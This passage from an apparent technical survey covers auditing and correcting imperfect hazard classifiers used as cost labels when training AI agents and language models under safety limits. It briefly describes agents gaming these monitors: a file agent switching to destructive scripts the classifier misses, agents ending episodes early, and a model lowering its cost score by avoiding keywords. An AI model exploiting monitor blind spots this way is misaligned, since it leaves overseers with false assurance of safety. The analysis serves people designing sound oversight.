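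Many teams review only the steps the classifier flags, because those steps are few and some of them are real hazards. This review can't show how many hazards the classifier misses, because the missed hazards are all in the unflagged steps. In the example, the review would find four real hazards per episode whether the classifier missed none and J were 4, missed half and J were 8, or missed 90% and J were 40.

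*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) presents a method that ranks the alarms a monitor has raised about an agent, so that a reviewer with time for only some of them finds as many false alarms as possible. This is useful for clearing a backlog, but it can't measure β. Without further correction, it also can't measure the share of alarms that are false, because the reviewer starts with the alarms most likely to be false.

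### How many steps to audit

If a fraction q of the steps labelled safe are hazards, an audit of n randomly chosen steps from that group will find no hazards with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. If the audit finds no hazards, setting this probability to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper confidence bound on q. For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

If 3,000 audits find no misses, q is at most about 0.1%, or about one missed hazard per 1,000-step episode. The example classifier misses exactly that many, and 3,000 audits would still find none of its misses about 5% of the time.

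The table gives the upper bound on missed hazards per episode for other results:

| Steps audited | No misses found | One found | Three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.6 |
| 3,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The required audit size depends on the limit d. If d is 25, an audit of 1,000 steps that finds no missed hazards shows that they account for at most three of the 25. If d is 1, the audit needs to cover at least 10,000 steps. Estimating β itself to within about 20% (one standard error) would take around 25 misses, and so about 25,000 audited steps.

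A clean audit limits the number of missed hazards, but the resulting limit on β also depends on how many hazards the classifier catches. If the classifier catches four hazards per episode and misses at most one, β is at most 20%. If the policy has become so safe that the classifier catches only 0.1 hazards per episode, the same limit of one missed hazard allows β to be as high as 91%.

Audits in practice are often much smaller. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) measures how often language models fail when given the same prompt many times, with another model as the judge. The paper describes a "lightweight audit" of 100 random outputs. Even 100 correct judgements out of 100 would be consistent with an error rate of 3%. That rate may be tolerable when one response in five is a failure, but on a 1,000-step task it could mean 30 missed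 hazards per episode. The paper also recommends a second audit that concentrates on borderline outputs.

### Auditing where misses are likely

Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, describe tasks with one rare case per million common ones, where most evaluation methods give poor estimates or cost too much. They propose labeling the informative cases more often and updating the choice of cases as labels come in.

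The classifier's scores offer a simple way to do this. Suppose 50 of the 986 steps labelled safe in each episode have borderline scores, and that these contain an average of 0.8 missed hazards per episode, while the other 936 contain 0.2. If the designer audits 1,000 borderline steps and 2,000 of the rest, the standard error of the estimated number of misses per episode is 0.37, compared with 0.57 for 3,000 steps drawn at random. A random audit would need about 7,400 steps to reach the same standard error of 0.37.

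A second labeller's disagreement can be better than the score for choosing which steps to audit. If the second labeller flags 20 of the 986 steps, and those 20 contain 90% of the misses, then 3,000 audits split the same way are as precise as about 15,000 random ones.

The weights keep such an estimate unbiased. With the score-based sample, the reviewers would find about 16 misses among the borderline steps. Without the weights, the estimate would be 16/3,000 × 986, or about five missed hazards per episode instead of one. With them, each of those 16 misses counts as 50/1,000 = 0.05 per episode, and a miss in the larger group counts as 936/2,000 = 0.47.

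Every step also needs some chance of being audited. A designer who audited only borderline steps would never find the file agent's clean-up scripts, which scored 0.01. A very small chance is almost as bad as none, because a single audited step can then change the estimate greatly. If the designer audited only 20 of the 187,200 low-scoring steps and one turned out to be a hazard, that one hazard would add 47 missed hazards per episode to the estimate.

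*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) develops the general version of this approach, which collects labels mostly where a model is uncertain, relies on its predictions elsewhere, and still gives valid confidence intervals. But *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. A model that is confident in its blind spots has poor uncertainty scores there, so a designer who suspects such blind spots should put a good share of the audits into a plain random sample.

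*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) divides cases into groups and varies the chance of selection within each group. It proves that, under mild conditions, this gives a smaller error than either technique alone.

### Auditing again as the policy changes

An audit measures label errors under the policy that produced the audited steps. In the three-action example, β rose from 1% to 90% as the agent moved from deletions to scripts, even though the classifier stayed the same.

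We can reuse an old audit by giving more weight to actions that the new policy takes more often. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, do something similar for decisions such as choosing new treatments in a clinical trial, where patients shouldn't fare much worse than under standard care. If the calibration data come from one hospital and the trial is in another with older patients, they give more weight to the older patients in the data. When the patient population changes abruptly, they pause and recompute the weights. When it drifts, they gradually reduce the weight of old data and use the standard treatment at every other step to collect new data.

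Reweighting works for age because the original data already include older patients, but the file agent's first audit would include hardly any scripts. Among 3,000 actions labelled safe, the initial policy would produce about three script runs, with a 4% chance of none. Once half of all episodes use a script, each of those three runs would need 500 times its original weight.

Fresh audits are far more informative. By the time scripts make up a tenth of episodes, 11% of the actions labelled safe are destructive, so 30 new audits would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. A designer can audit a small sample from every batch to catch large changes early, and save the large audits for when the agent adopts a new kind of action and for the final policy. The designer can also have a stronger checker review a share of the classifier's decisions during training.

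### Measuring a critic on the actions the policy takes

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such a measurement on trained policies. Its method, FOCAL, learns from a fixed dataset and trains a hazard critic to predict whether an action leads to a violation now or later. At each step the policy proposes 16 actions, and FOCAL discards those the critic predicts to be hazardous. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest predicted reward. If none remain, it takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard.

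This procedure selects actions that the critic classifies as safe and that have high expected reward, so the critic's error rate on the dataset's actions may poorly predict its error rate on the selected ones. Keswani and colleagues instead ran the trained policies and checked the critic's classification of every action the policies took. A step counted as unsafe if a violation occurred at that step or later in the episode.

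The paper treats "safe" as the positive class, so its false-positive rate is β, the share of unsafe steps that the critic labeled safe, and its false-negative rate is α.

| Task | Steps | Miss rate β | False-alarm rate α | Unsafe steps among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 9.2% | 0% |
| SwimmerVelocity | 20,000 | undefined | 20.3% | 0% |
| DroneRun | 4,000 | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.6% |
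| CarCircle | 6,000 | 12.5% | 21.9% | 3.0% |
| AntCircle | 9,333 | 22.1% | 31.2% | 10.3% |

On three tasks, the critic classified between an eighth and a quarter of the unsafe steps as safe. Its false-alarm rate was also high, with an α of 32% on DroneRun. The agent takes a rejected action only when the critic has rejected all 16, so the critic rejected all 16 actions on almost a third of DroneRun's safe steps.

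The two velocity tasks had no violations, so β is undefined for them. The 20,000 steps are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because they aren't independent. One late violation makes every earlier step in its episode unsafe. The steps amount to about 20 episodes without a violation, so up to 14% of episodes could still contain one.

The test has several limitations. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight labels blame early actions for later mistakes, so the table measures the critic and the policy together. They give no error rates for the dataset's actions or for an earlier policy, so the figures don't show whether training made the critic's errors worse. The CarCircle row is also hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, which report an average cost of 0.00 on that task. The simulator supplied the true costs for free, but a designer without one would have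 to pay reviewers.

### A held-out test on the cost model's scores

After measuring the errors, the designer still has to decide whether to accept the trained policy. Chittepu and colleagues, whose cost model learned from comparisons alone, built such a decision into training. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), aims to limit the probability δ of returning a language model whose mean cost score is above a threshold τ:

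1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set. In the experiments the test set had 4,000 prompts.
2. Train the language model with a Lagrange multiplier under a pessimistic constraint, which requires the mean score plus a margin to be at most τ.
3. Generate a response to each test prompt, score it with the cost model and compute an upper confidence bound on the mean score.
4. Return the language model if the bound is at most τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

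The margin in training is there because the optimiser sees the training prompts over and over, so the model tends to look safer on them than on new ones. It equals the standard deviation of the scores times

4t/√B + 2t/√n

where B is the batch size, n is the size of the test set, and t is about 1.3 for δ = 10%. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With batches of 128 and a standard deviation of 5, the margin is about 2.5, so for τ = 0 the mean score has to be −2.5 or lower.

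The test itself is much less demanding. Its bound is the mean plus t times the standard deviation divided by √n, which adds only 0.10 in this example, so a mean of −0.2 would pass and one of −0.05 would fail. This bound assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 responses. The paper also gives a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires the scores to have a known range. For scores between −20 and 20, it would add 0.68.

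In 30 trials with a small language model and δ = 10%, every candidate passed the test and none exceeded the threshold on a large separate dataset. Zero failures in 30 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, so the result barely supports the 10% guarantee, and only if we ignore that the trials resampled the same data. The trials provide little evidence that the test can catch a bad model, because it rejected no candidates. In a single run at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

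### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof relies on each test score being an unbiased estimate of the language model's harm, which is true by definition because the paper defines harm as the expected score. If the cost model gave every response a score of −1, the mean would be −1 with no variation, every language model would pass at τ = 0, and the theorem would still hold.

A less extreme cost model might give harmless responses −2 and one kind of harmful response −3. If 10% of responses are of that kind, the mean score is −2.1. Adding test prompts narrows the interval around −2.1, so the test supports the wrong conclusion with higher confidence. The 30 trials couldn't have exposed such an error, because the same cost model evaluated them.

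The best evidence that doesn't depend on the cost model is a comparison by GPT-4 on 100 prompts. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29, with 25 ties. This favours HC-RLHF, but the lead is barely larger than chance would explain, and the comparison doesn't measure how often either method produces harmful responses.

Real cost models can be wrong in both directions. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the Safe RLHF cost model responds to keywords more than to meaning. It penalises harmless responses that contain words such as "dangerous", and it can miss harmful ones that avoid such words. The paper promotes a rival classifier, so it may be harsher than an independent evaluation. If its account is right, a language model could lower its cost score by avoiding those words without becoming less harmful. It could then pass a held-out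 test that uses the same cost model, even though the test's formal guarantee would still hold.

The guarantee also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the test set. Chittepu and colleagues mention that users may rephrase requests to evade detection, which would change both the prompts and the cost model's errors.

### Using audited labels in the test

To fix this, the designer keeps the split and the confidence bound but replaces the scores with reviewers' labels. If the limit is 2% harmful responses, for example, the designer generates responses to new prompts, has reviewers label them, and accepts the model if the upper confidence bound on the harmful share is at most 2%.

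A model passes at 95% confidence if none of 149 sampled responses is harmful. But a model with a true harmful-response rate of 1% would pass this test less than a quarter of the time. To pass such a model about 90% of the time, the designer needs about 1,300 labels and can accept up to 17 harmful responses.

Classifier labels can still make the reviewers' work go further. Following Zrnic and Candès, the designer starts from the classifier's label for every response and corrects it wherever there is an audit:

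harmful share = average of [s + (a/p)(y − s)]

Here s is the classifier's label, y is the reviewer's label, p is the probability that the response is audited, and a is 1 if it was audited and 0 if not. The correction makes the estimate unbiased no matter how inaccurate the classifier is.

Suppose the classifier flags 120 of 4,000 responses. Reviewers check all 120 and find 40 harmful. They also check a quarter of the other 3,880 (970 responses) and find two more. Each of these two represents four harmful responses, so the estimate is (120 − 80 + 8)/4,000 = 1.2%, with an upper bound of about 1.7%. The model passes, although it would have failed on the classifier's own figure of 3%. A plain random sample of 1,090 responses would have given an upper bound of about 1.9%, so this method is only modestly more precise here. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from harmful responses that the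 classifier missed.

A better classifier reduces the need for human labels but doesn't remove it. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) makes this argument for ranking language models. No automated judge reproduces every human judgement, so human sampling has to continue at some rate.

The same test works for a limit on hazards per episode. In the audit at the start of this section, the estimate of J was 5.0 and the upper end of its interval was 7.0. The policy would pass with a limit of 8 and fail with a limit of 6, even though the estimate is below 6. If it fails, the designer could audit more steps, provided the plan allowed for this in advance, or train a safer policy.

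A new policy needs a new test set, because repeatedly choosing policies by their results on the same responses or prompts makes the test set part of training. Even with fresh test sets, a designer who tests ten policies that are all slightly over the limit at δ = 10% has up to a 65% chance of accepting at least one. Dividing δ by the number of planned attempts keeps the overall risk to at most 10%, but each test then needs more labels.

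## Correcting labels and limits when error rates are known

An audit gives the designer estimates of α and β. If the label error is uniform, these two numbers are enough to make training enforce the intended limit with the same imperfect classifier.

### Two equivalent repairs

The first repair changes the labels. The designer replaces each label by

corrected label = (label − α) / (1 − α − β)

With α = 1% and β = 20%, a flagged step gets a cost of 0.99/0.79 = 1.253, and an unflagged step gets −0.01/0.79 = −0.0127. Neither number is the right cost for any single step, but the averages are right:

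- Hazardous step: 0.8 × 1.253 − 0.2 × 0.0127 = 1
- Safe step: 0.01 × 1.253 − 0.99 × 0.0127 = 0

Suppose an agent causes 20 real hazards in 1,000 steps. Its labelled cost is 25.8, so λ would rise under a limit of 25. Its corrected cost is (25.8 − 10)/0.79 = 20, so λ correctly falls.

The second repair leaves the labels alone and moves the limit to the labelled cost of an agent with exactly d real hazards:

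repaired limit = αH + (1 − α − β)d

For d = 25, the repaired limit is 10 + 19.75 = 29.75. For the file agent, with α = 2.5%, β = 25% and a limit of 2, it is 6.45. Repairing the limit also stops the multiplier from growing without bound. At α = 3% with no missed hazards, no policy could keep the labelled cost within 25, but the repaired limit is 54.25.

Both repairs allow the same policies, because dividing the second inequality by 0.79 gives the first. However, λ settles 1.27 times as high when designers move the limit than when they correct the labels. With the plain update, correcting the labels also has the same effect as multiplying the step size by 1.6, because the factor 1/0.79 enters both the λ update and the policy update.

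Corrected labels are negative for most steps, which some software may not handle properly. If the code clips negative costs at zero, safe steps have an average cost of 0.0125, and the false-alarm floor returns at 12.5 per episode, higher than the original 10. A cost critic that can only predict positive values causes a similar problem.

### When episodes end early

The corrections are no longer equivalent if the agent can end an episode. Correcting the labels still works, because safe steps have an average cost of zero, however many the agent takes. The file agent's 60 harmless actions for merging reports then have an expected penalty of zero, so it no longer gains by stopping early.

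A corrected limit of 29.75 assumes 1,000 steps. If the agent shortens its episodes to 500 steps, false alarms account for only 5 of the 29.75, and the limit allows 24.75/0.79 = 31.3 real hazards. The designer could recompute the limit from the average episode length, so that the multiplier update compares costs with the right limit. But the policy update would still penalize every step by λα, so the agent would still have an incentive to end episodes early. Correcting the labels is therefore better for tasks of varying length.

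### How the correction amplifies noise

As α + β approaches 1, the labels carry less information about hazards, and the correction has to amplify the remaining signal. The table assumes α = 1%, 25 real hazards per 1,000-step episode, independent errors and a batch of 20 episodes. The last column gives the standard deviation of the corrected cost.

| Miss rate β | Cost of a flagged step | Repaired limit | Typical error in estimated true cost |
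|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 34.75 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 29.75 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 22.25 | 2.1 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 14.75 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 24.8 | 11.0 | 18 |

In the last row, an estimate that should be 25 could easily come out at 7 or 43. Moving the limit instead doesn't help, because at β = 95% a perfectly safe agent and one with 25 hazards differ by only one flag per episode, while the number of false alarms varies by about three from one episode to the next.

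### From noisy classes to noisy rewards

The correction comes from supervised learning, where researchers have long studied class-conditional noise, in which each class has its own constant probability of being mislabeled. Cai and colleagues credit Natarajan and colleagues (2013) with the unbiased estimators that later corrections build on. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) applied the idea to rewards. It replaces each observed reward with a "surrogate" whose average equals the true reward, which requires knowing the error rates.

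That method also covers rewards with more than two values, which matters when hazards are graded by severity. The designer then needs a confusion matrix, a table of the probability that each true value is observed as each possible value. Suppose a minor hazard costs 1 and a severe one 5, and the classifier labels safe steps and minor hazards correctly but labels 60% of severe hazards safe, 30% minor and 10% severe. A severe hazard then has an average labelled cost of 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, less than a minor one, so the agent would prefer it. To restore the average to 5, the designer has to assign a cost of 47 to each "severe" label.

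*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. It stresses that such noise can change which policy is best, as in the graded example.

### Correcting a verifier's rewards

Cai and colleagues apply the method to language models that learn mathematics from a verifier, a program that marks each answer right or wrong. Their "backward" correction applies the label formula above to rewards. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14.

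Their "forward" correction needs only the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. If that share is 0.2, accepted answers get a weight of 0.2 and rejected answers get −0.8. Right answers have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, their average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Making wrong answers less likely makes right answers more likely, so the average update points in the correct direction and is 0.7 times as long as it would be with error-free labels. The correction doesn't divide by a small number, so it avoids the growth in variance.

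To estimate how often the verifier rejects right answers during training, Cai and colleagues send a random 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier, a small language model called TinyV. Suppose the first verifier accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV accepts 10 of the 60 it checks. This implies that the first verifier rejected about 100 right answers, a rate of 100/(100 + 400) = 20%. The calculation assumes that every accepted answer is right. The same assumption would understate β for a hazard classifier with many false alarms. With 25 real hazards in 1,000 cases, α = 1% and β = 20%, the classifier would miss 5 hazards, catch 20 and raise 9.75 false alarms on average, so the estimate would be 5/(5 + 29.75), or 14%.

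The researchers trained four models with a rule-based checker, with a language model as the judge, with appeals alone, and with appeals plus the forward correction. The table gives the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across six mathematics tests:

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
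| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction had the best average for every model. Appeals alone restore reward to right answers, but they did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, possibly because the second verifier also accepts wrong answers. On 500 answers from one model, the rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

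Cai and colleagues also added artificial noise. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format. Uncorrected training lowered the smallest Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward correction to 31.9%. In another test, with constant error rates, uncorrected training damaged Llama's general abilities as well. Its score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. The two corrected versions scored 73.8% and 74.2%.

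These gains are surprisingly large, because under constant error rates the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, and multiplying rewards by 0.7 only makes it smaller. The benefit must come from something else, such as the size of the updates relative to the KL penalty or how the algorithm scales rewards.

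Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the standard algorithm here, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues show that this cancels both corrections, except for the effect of a tiny stabilising constant, so their corrected versions leave out the standard scaling. None of the variants they list leaves out the scaling while keeping the rewards uncorrected, so the experiments can't show how much of the gain comes from the correction and how much from the change in scaling.

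### A grid of verifier error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that uncorrected training can tolerate a lot of noise. They trained a language model, Qwen3 8B, to write short Python programs, with a reward equal to the share of three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they inverted all test results for a whole group of answers with some probability, and they evaluated the trained model with correct results:

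| Share of groups inverted | Average test score late in training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

At 20% noise, the loss was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 to a gain of 1.8. Training tolerates this noise because the average push on the policy keeps its direction, at 60% of its original size. Inverting a whole group reverses its advantages, so four groups in five push the policy the right way and one pushes it back.

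The researchers also varied the two kinds of error separately. A false negative here turns passed tests into failures, and a false positive turns failures into passes. Nearly every cell is the best score from a single run, compared with 0.487 before training:

| False-negative rate | 5% false positives | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.887 | 0.878 |
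| 15% | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.886 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.875 | 0.864 |
| 40% | 0.891 | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.851 | 0.823 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.843 | 0.781 |

This grid can't show which error is worse, because each error affects a whole group at once. If only one kind occurs, every answer in the group gets the same reward, so the group provides no signal about correctness. If both occur, the advantages reverse. With rates of 40% and 5%, 57% of groups stay intact, 41% lose their signal and 2% reverse, regardless of which error has which rate. Cells that swap the two rates therefore differ essentially by chance. The two cells with rates of 50% and 15% differ by 2.6 points, which suggests that other small differences in the grid also mean little.

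The model scored 0.781 even with both error rates at 50%, where the test results carry no information. The researchers did not corrupt the penalty for failing to produce a code block, so the model could still learn to format its answers. Taking the best score from each run also makes noisy runs look better.

Other kinds of error did more damage. Inverting individual test results at a 10% rate gave a final score of 0.852, compared with 0.884 for clean training. When a small language model judged the programs instead, the score peaked at 0.704 and ended at 0.652, although the judge recognised more than 90% of passing results. The judge's scores kept rising while the real test score fell. Plesner and colleagues caution that their artificial noise has no persistent blind spots, because they draw new errors each time a prompt appears.

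### Why limits are less tolerant than rewards

Despite these results, a hazard classifier with 20% errors can be too inaccurate for a cost constraint. In a 1,000-step episode, a false-alarm rate of 20% adds about 200 hazards to the labelled cost, so no policy can meet a limit of 25.

GRPO's normalisation cancels the effect of label errors on average rewards. For example, four answers with true rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 become +1, −1, −1 and +1 after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Error rates of 20% in both directions change the average rewards to 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and the same normalisation turns these averages back into +1, −1, −1 and +1. Subtracting the mean removes the constant that false positives add, and dividing by the standard deviation restores the gap that the errors shrink. The results for individual noisy groups still vary.

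The multiplier update compares a sum with a fixed limit, so it corrects neither distortion. Whole-group inversion would be especially destructive. In a 1,000-step episode with 25 hazards, it would label 975 steps as hazardous. If it happened to one in twenty such episodes, the average labelled cost would be 72.5.

The policy update is closer to the reward case, so a designer can standardise costs for it but must pass unstandardised costs to the multiplier update. The forward correction can likewise guide the policy but can't set λ, because it recovers a direction and not the number of hazards.

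### Rescaling a fairness tolerance

Work on fair classification contains a close parallel. Here a constraint limits how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, but the records of who belongs to which group may be wrong. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, show that the designer only has to shrink the tolerance:

tolerance for recorded groups = (1 − α − β) × tolerance for true groups

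In this formula, α and β are the shares of each recorded group that really belong to the other group, not flip rates. Suppose a classifier predicts that 60% of one group and 40% of another will reoffend, a gap of 20 points. If 15% of each recorded group belongs to the other, the recorded rates are 57% and 43%, so the recorded gap is 14 points, or 0.7 times the true gap.

Lamy and colleagues tested the rule on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, after randomly flipping 15% of the race labels. The model trained with the original tolerance strongly violated the constraint on the true groups, while rescaling the tolerance roughly met it with a small loss of accuracy. Results were similar on data about law students, where the noise affected only one group. They also tried wrong noise rates on this data, and the method still worked well as long as the estimates were reasonably accurate.

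*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) estimates how noise changes the fairness measure instead of rescaling the tolerance. Its method also handles more than two groups and measures that are ratios. Hazards per completed task is also a ratio, so to limit it the designer would have to correct the hazard count before dividing by the number of completed tasks.

The fairness formula compares two groups, so a constant that affects both cancels out, leaving no counterpart to the false-alarm floor αH. The same happens when a cost constraint compares the agent with a reference policy over episodes of equal length. Suppose the designer allows the agent at most five more hazards per episode than the reference policy. At α = 1% and β = 20%, the agent's labelled cost may then exceed the reference policy's by at most 0.79 × 5 = 3.95. An error of one percentage point in α changes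 this limit by only 0.05. The drawback is that the constraint allows however many hazards the reference policy causes, and the designer still has to find out that number.

### Correcting a limit on missed cases

In Neyman–Pearson classification, a classifier must keep the more serious kind of error below a set level and make the other kind as rare as possible. For example, a medical test might be allowed to miss at most 5% of ill patients and, within that limit, have to misdiagnose as few healthy people as possible. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when some of the labels in the training data are wrong.

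One example uses normally distributed scores, which can be read as the results of a medical test. Of the people recorded as ill, 15% are healthy, and of those recorded as healthy, 15% are ill. The test declares people healthy if their score is above a threshold, and it may miss at most 5% of ill patients. A threshold of 2.52 clears 5% of the people recorded as ill, but most of those it clears are healthy, so it misses only 0.6% of ill patients. This threshold is too strict, and wrongly diagnoses 70% of healthy people, compared with 36% at the threshold that would miss exactly 5% of ill patients.

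The remedy again uses only noisy data and the error rates. The threshold clears 5.0% of people recorded as ill and 25.7% of those recorded as healthy, a gap of 20.7 percentage points. Multiplying the gap by 0.15/0.70 gives 4.4 points, the part of the apparent 5.0% error that comes from wrong records. Subtracting it leaves the true error of 0.6%, so the designer can lower the threshold.

Ignoring noise thus makes this constraint too strict and the fairness constraint too loose, while a hazard limit can be too strict or too loose. Yao and colleagues also found that using unbiased estimates of the noise did not keep the serious error below its level with high probability, because an unbiased estimate is often too high and therefore overcorrects. They instead ask experts for figures that deliberately understate the noise. For a hazard limit, the cautious choice is a low α and a high β, since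 both lower the repaired limit.

### When the error rates are slightly wrong

The hazard correction is very sensitive to α. Suppose the true false-positive rate α is 1%, the false-negative rate is 20%, and an agent causes 25 hazards per 1,000-step episode, for an expected labelled cost of 29.75. If the designer believes that α is 2%, the corrected cost is (29.75 − 20)/0.78 = 12.5, half the true cost of 25. For an agent that causes no hazards, the same mistake gives −12.8, so in both cases overestimating α by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about 13.

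The table shows what the repaired limit really allows when the designer uses the wrong rates. The intended limit is 25.

| Assumed α | Assumed β | Repaired limit | Real hazards allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 29.75 | 25.0 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 24.9 | 18.8 |
| 1.5% | 20% | 34.6 | 31.2 |
| 2% | 20% | 39.5 | 37.3 |
| 1% | 10% | 32.25 | 28.2 |
| 1% | 30% | 27.25 | 21.8 |

Without correction, the labels enforce a limit of 19.0. An error of half a percentage point in α therefore makes the corrected limit about as inaccurate as the uncorrected one, and overestimating α is worse than not correcting because it permits extra hazards. An error of ten percentage points in β causes only about half as much inaccuracy.

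α is also the easier rate to measure. After the audit in the previous section, the remaining uncertainty in α changes the number of real hazards allowed by only about one. For β, using the low end of its range (5%) would allow 29.7 real hazards, and using the high end (42%) would allow 18.0.

Cai and colleagues also tested their reward corrections with noise rates that were wrong by up to ten percentage points. The forward correction performed about the same. The backward correction still worked well when they underestimated the noise but got worse when they overestimated it. An error of ten points would be far too large for a hazard limit. If the designer assumed α = 11% instead of 1%, the repaired limit would allow about 148 hazards instead of 25.

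### Errors that depend on the action

A single pair of rates can't correct errors concentrated on particular actions. In the three-action example, the classifier caught every harmful deletion but no harmful scripts, and the audit of the initial policy would give α = 0 and β = 1%. The correction then raises the cost of a deletion from 1 to 1.01 and leaves the cost of a script at 0.

Repeating the audit later doesn't solve this. Once scripts cause 90% of the hazards, β is 90% and a flagged deletion counts as 10. The corrected total is right, so λ rises, but the penalty still falls only on deletions. When the agent stops using deletions, its corrected cost is zero even though it destroys something in every episode.

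Using separate error rates for each kind of action works better, provided the classifier sometimes catches each kind. Suppose it flags 20% of scripts. Without correction, the agent switched to scripts and half of its episodes were hazardous. If each flagged script counts as 5, scripts and deletions both have an average cost of 1, and the best policy is again hazardous in only 10% of episodes. If the classifier never flags scripts, β is 100% for them, so when α = 0 the formula's divisor, 1 − α − β, is zero. The designer then needs a different source of labels.

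## Enforcing a constraint when error rates are uncertain

The 200-episode audit put α between 0.9% and 1.1%, but β anywhere from 5% to 42%. Rates this uncertain don't determine the exact repaired limit, but a designer can still compute a limit on labelled cost that keeps true cost at or below d for every pair of rates in the intervals.

### A limit that is safe for every plausible rate

If the label error is uniform, the repaired limit can be written as

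α(H − d) + (1 − β)d

It is lowest at the lowest plausible false-alarm rate and the highest plausible miss rate:

safe limit = α_low(H − d) + (1 − β_high)d

Suppose H is 1,000, d is 25, α is between 0.5% and 1.5%, and β is between 10% and 40%. The safe limit is 0.005 × 975 + 0.6 × 25 = 19.9. A policy that stays within this limit causes at most 25 hazards on average, whatever the true rates are within these ranges.

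How strict the limit is depends on the true error rates. If α is 0.5% and β is 40%, it allows exactly 25 hazards. If α is 1% and β is 20%, it allows 12.5. If α is 1.5% and β is 10%, it allows only (19.9 − 15)/0.885, or about 5.5. A stricter limit can greatly reduce the return. In the PointGoal runs of Spoor and colleagues, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced it by 71%.

The table shows the effect of widening the intervals. The second row uses the audit's intervals, and the last column uses the least favourable rates in each row.

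| Range of α | Range of β | Safe limit on labelled cost | Hazards allowed if α = 1%, β = 20% | Fewest hazards it might allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% exactly | 20% exactly | 29.75 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.9–1.1% | 5–42% | 23.3 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| 0.5–1.5% | 10–40% | 19.9 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5–1.5% | 10–60% | 14.9 | 6.2 | infeasible |
| 0–2% | 10–40% | 15.0 | 6.3 | infeasible |

In the last two rows, an agent that never causes a hazard could still exceed the limit through false alarms alone, and λ would then grow without bound. To rule this out, the interval for α must satisfy

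α_high − α_low ≤ (1 − α_low − β_high) × d/H

With α_low = 0.5% and β_high = 40%, the interval can be at most 1.5 percentage points wide for d = 25 and 0.6 points wide for d = 10. The range of 0.5–1.5% is therefore too wide for d = 10.

It is usually better to narrow α first. If the designer knew that α was exactly 1% and β was still between 10% and 40%, the limit would allow at least 16.6 hazards. If the designer instead knew that β was exactly 20% and α was still between 0.5% and 1.5%, the limit would allow at least 12.6. As the audit showed, α is also easier to measure.

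Safety depends only on the lower bound on α and the upper bound on β. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the limit has at most a 5% chance of being unsafe. The other two bounds affect only how much reward the agent might lose.

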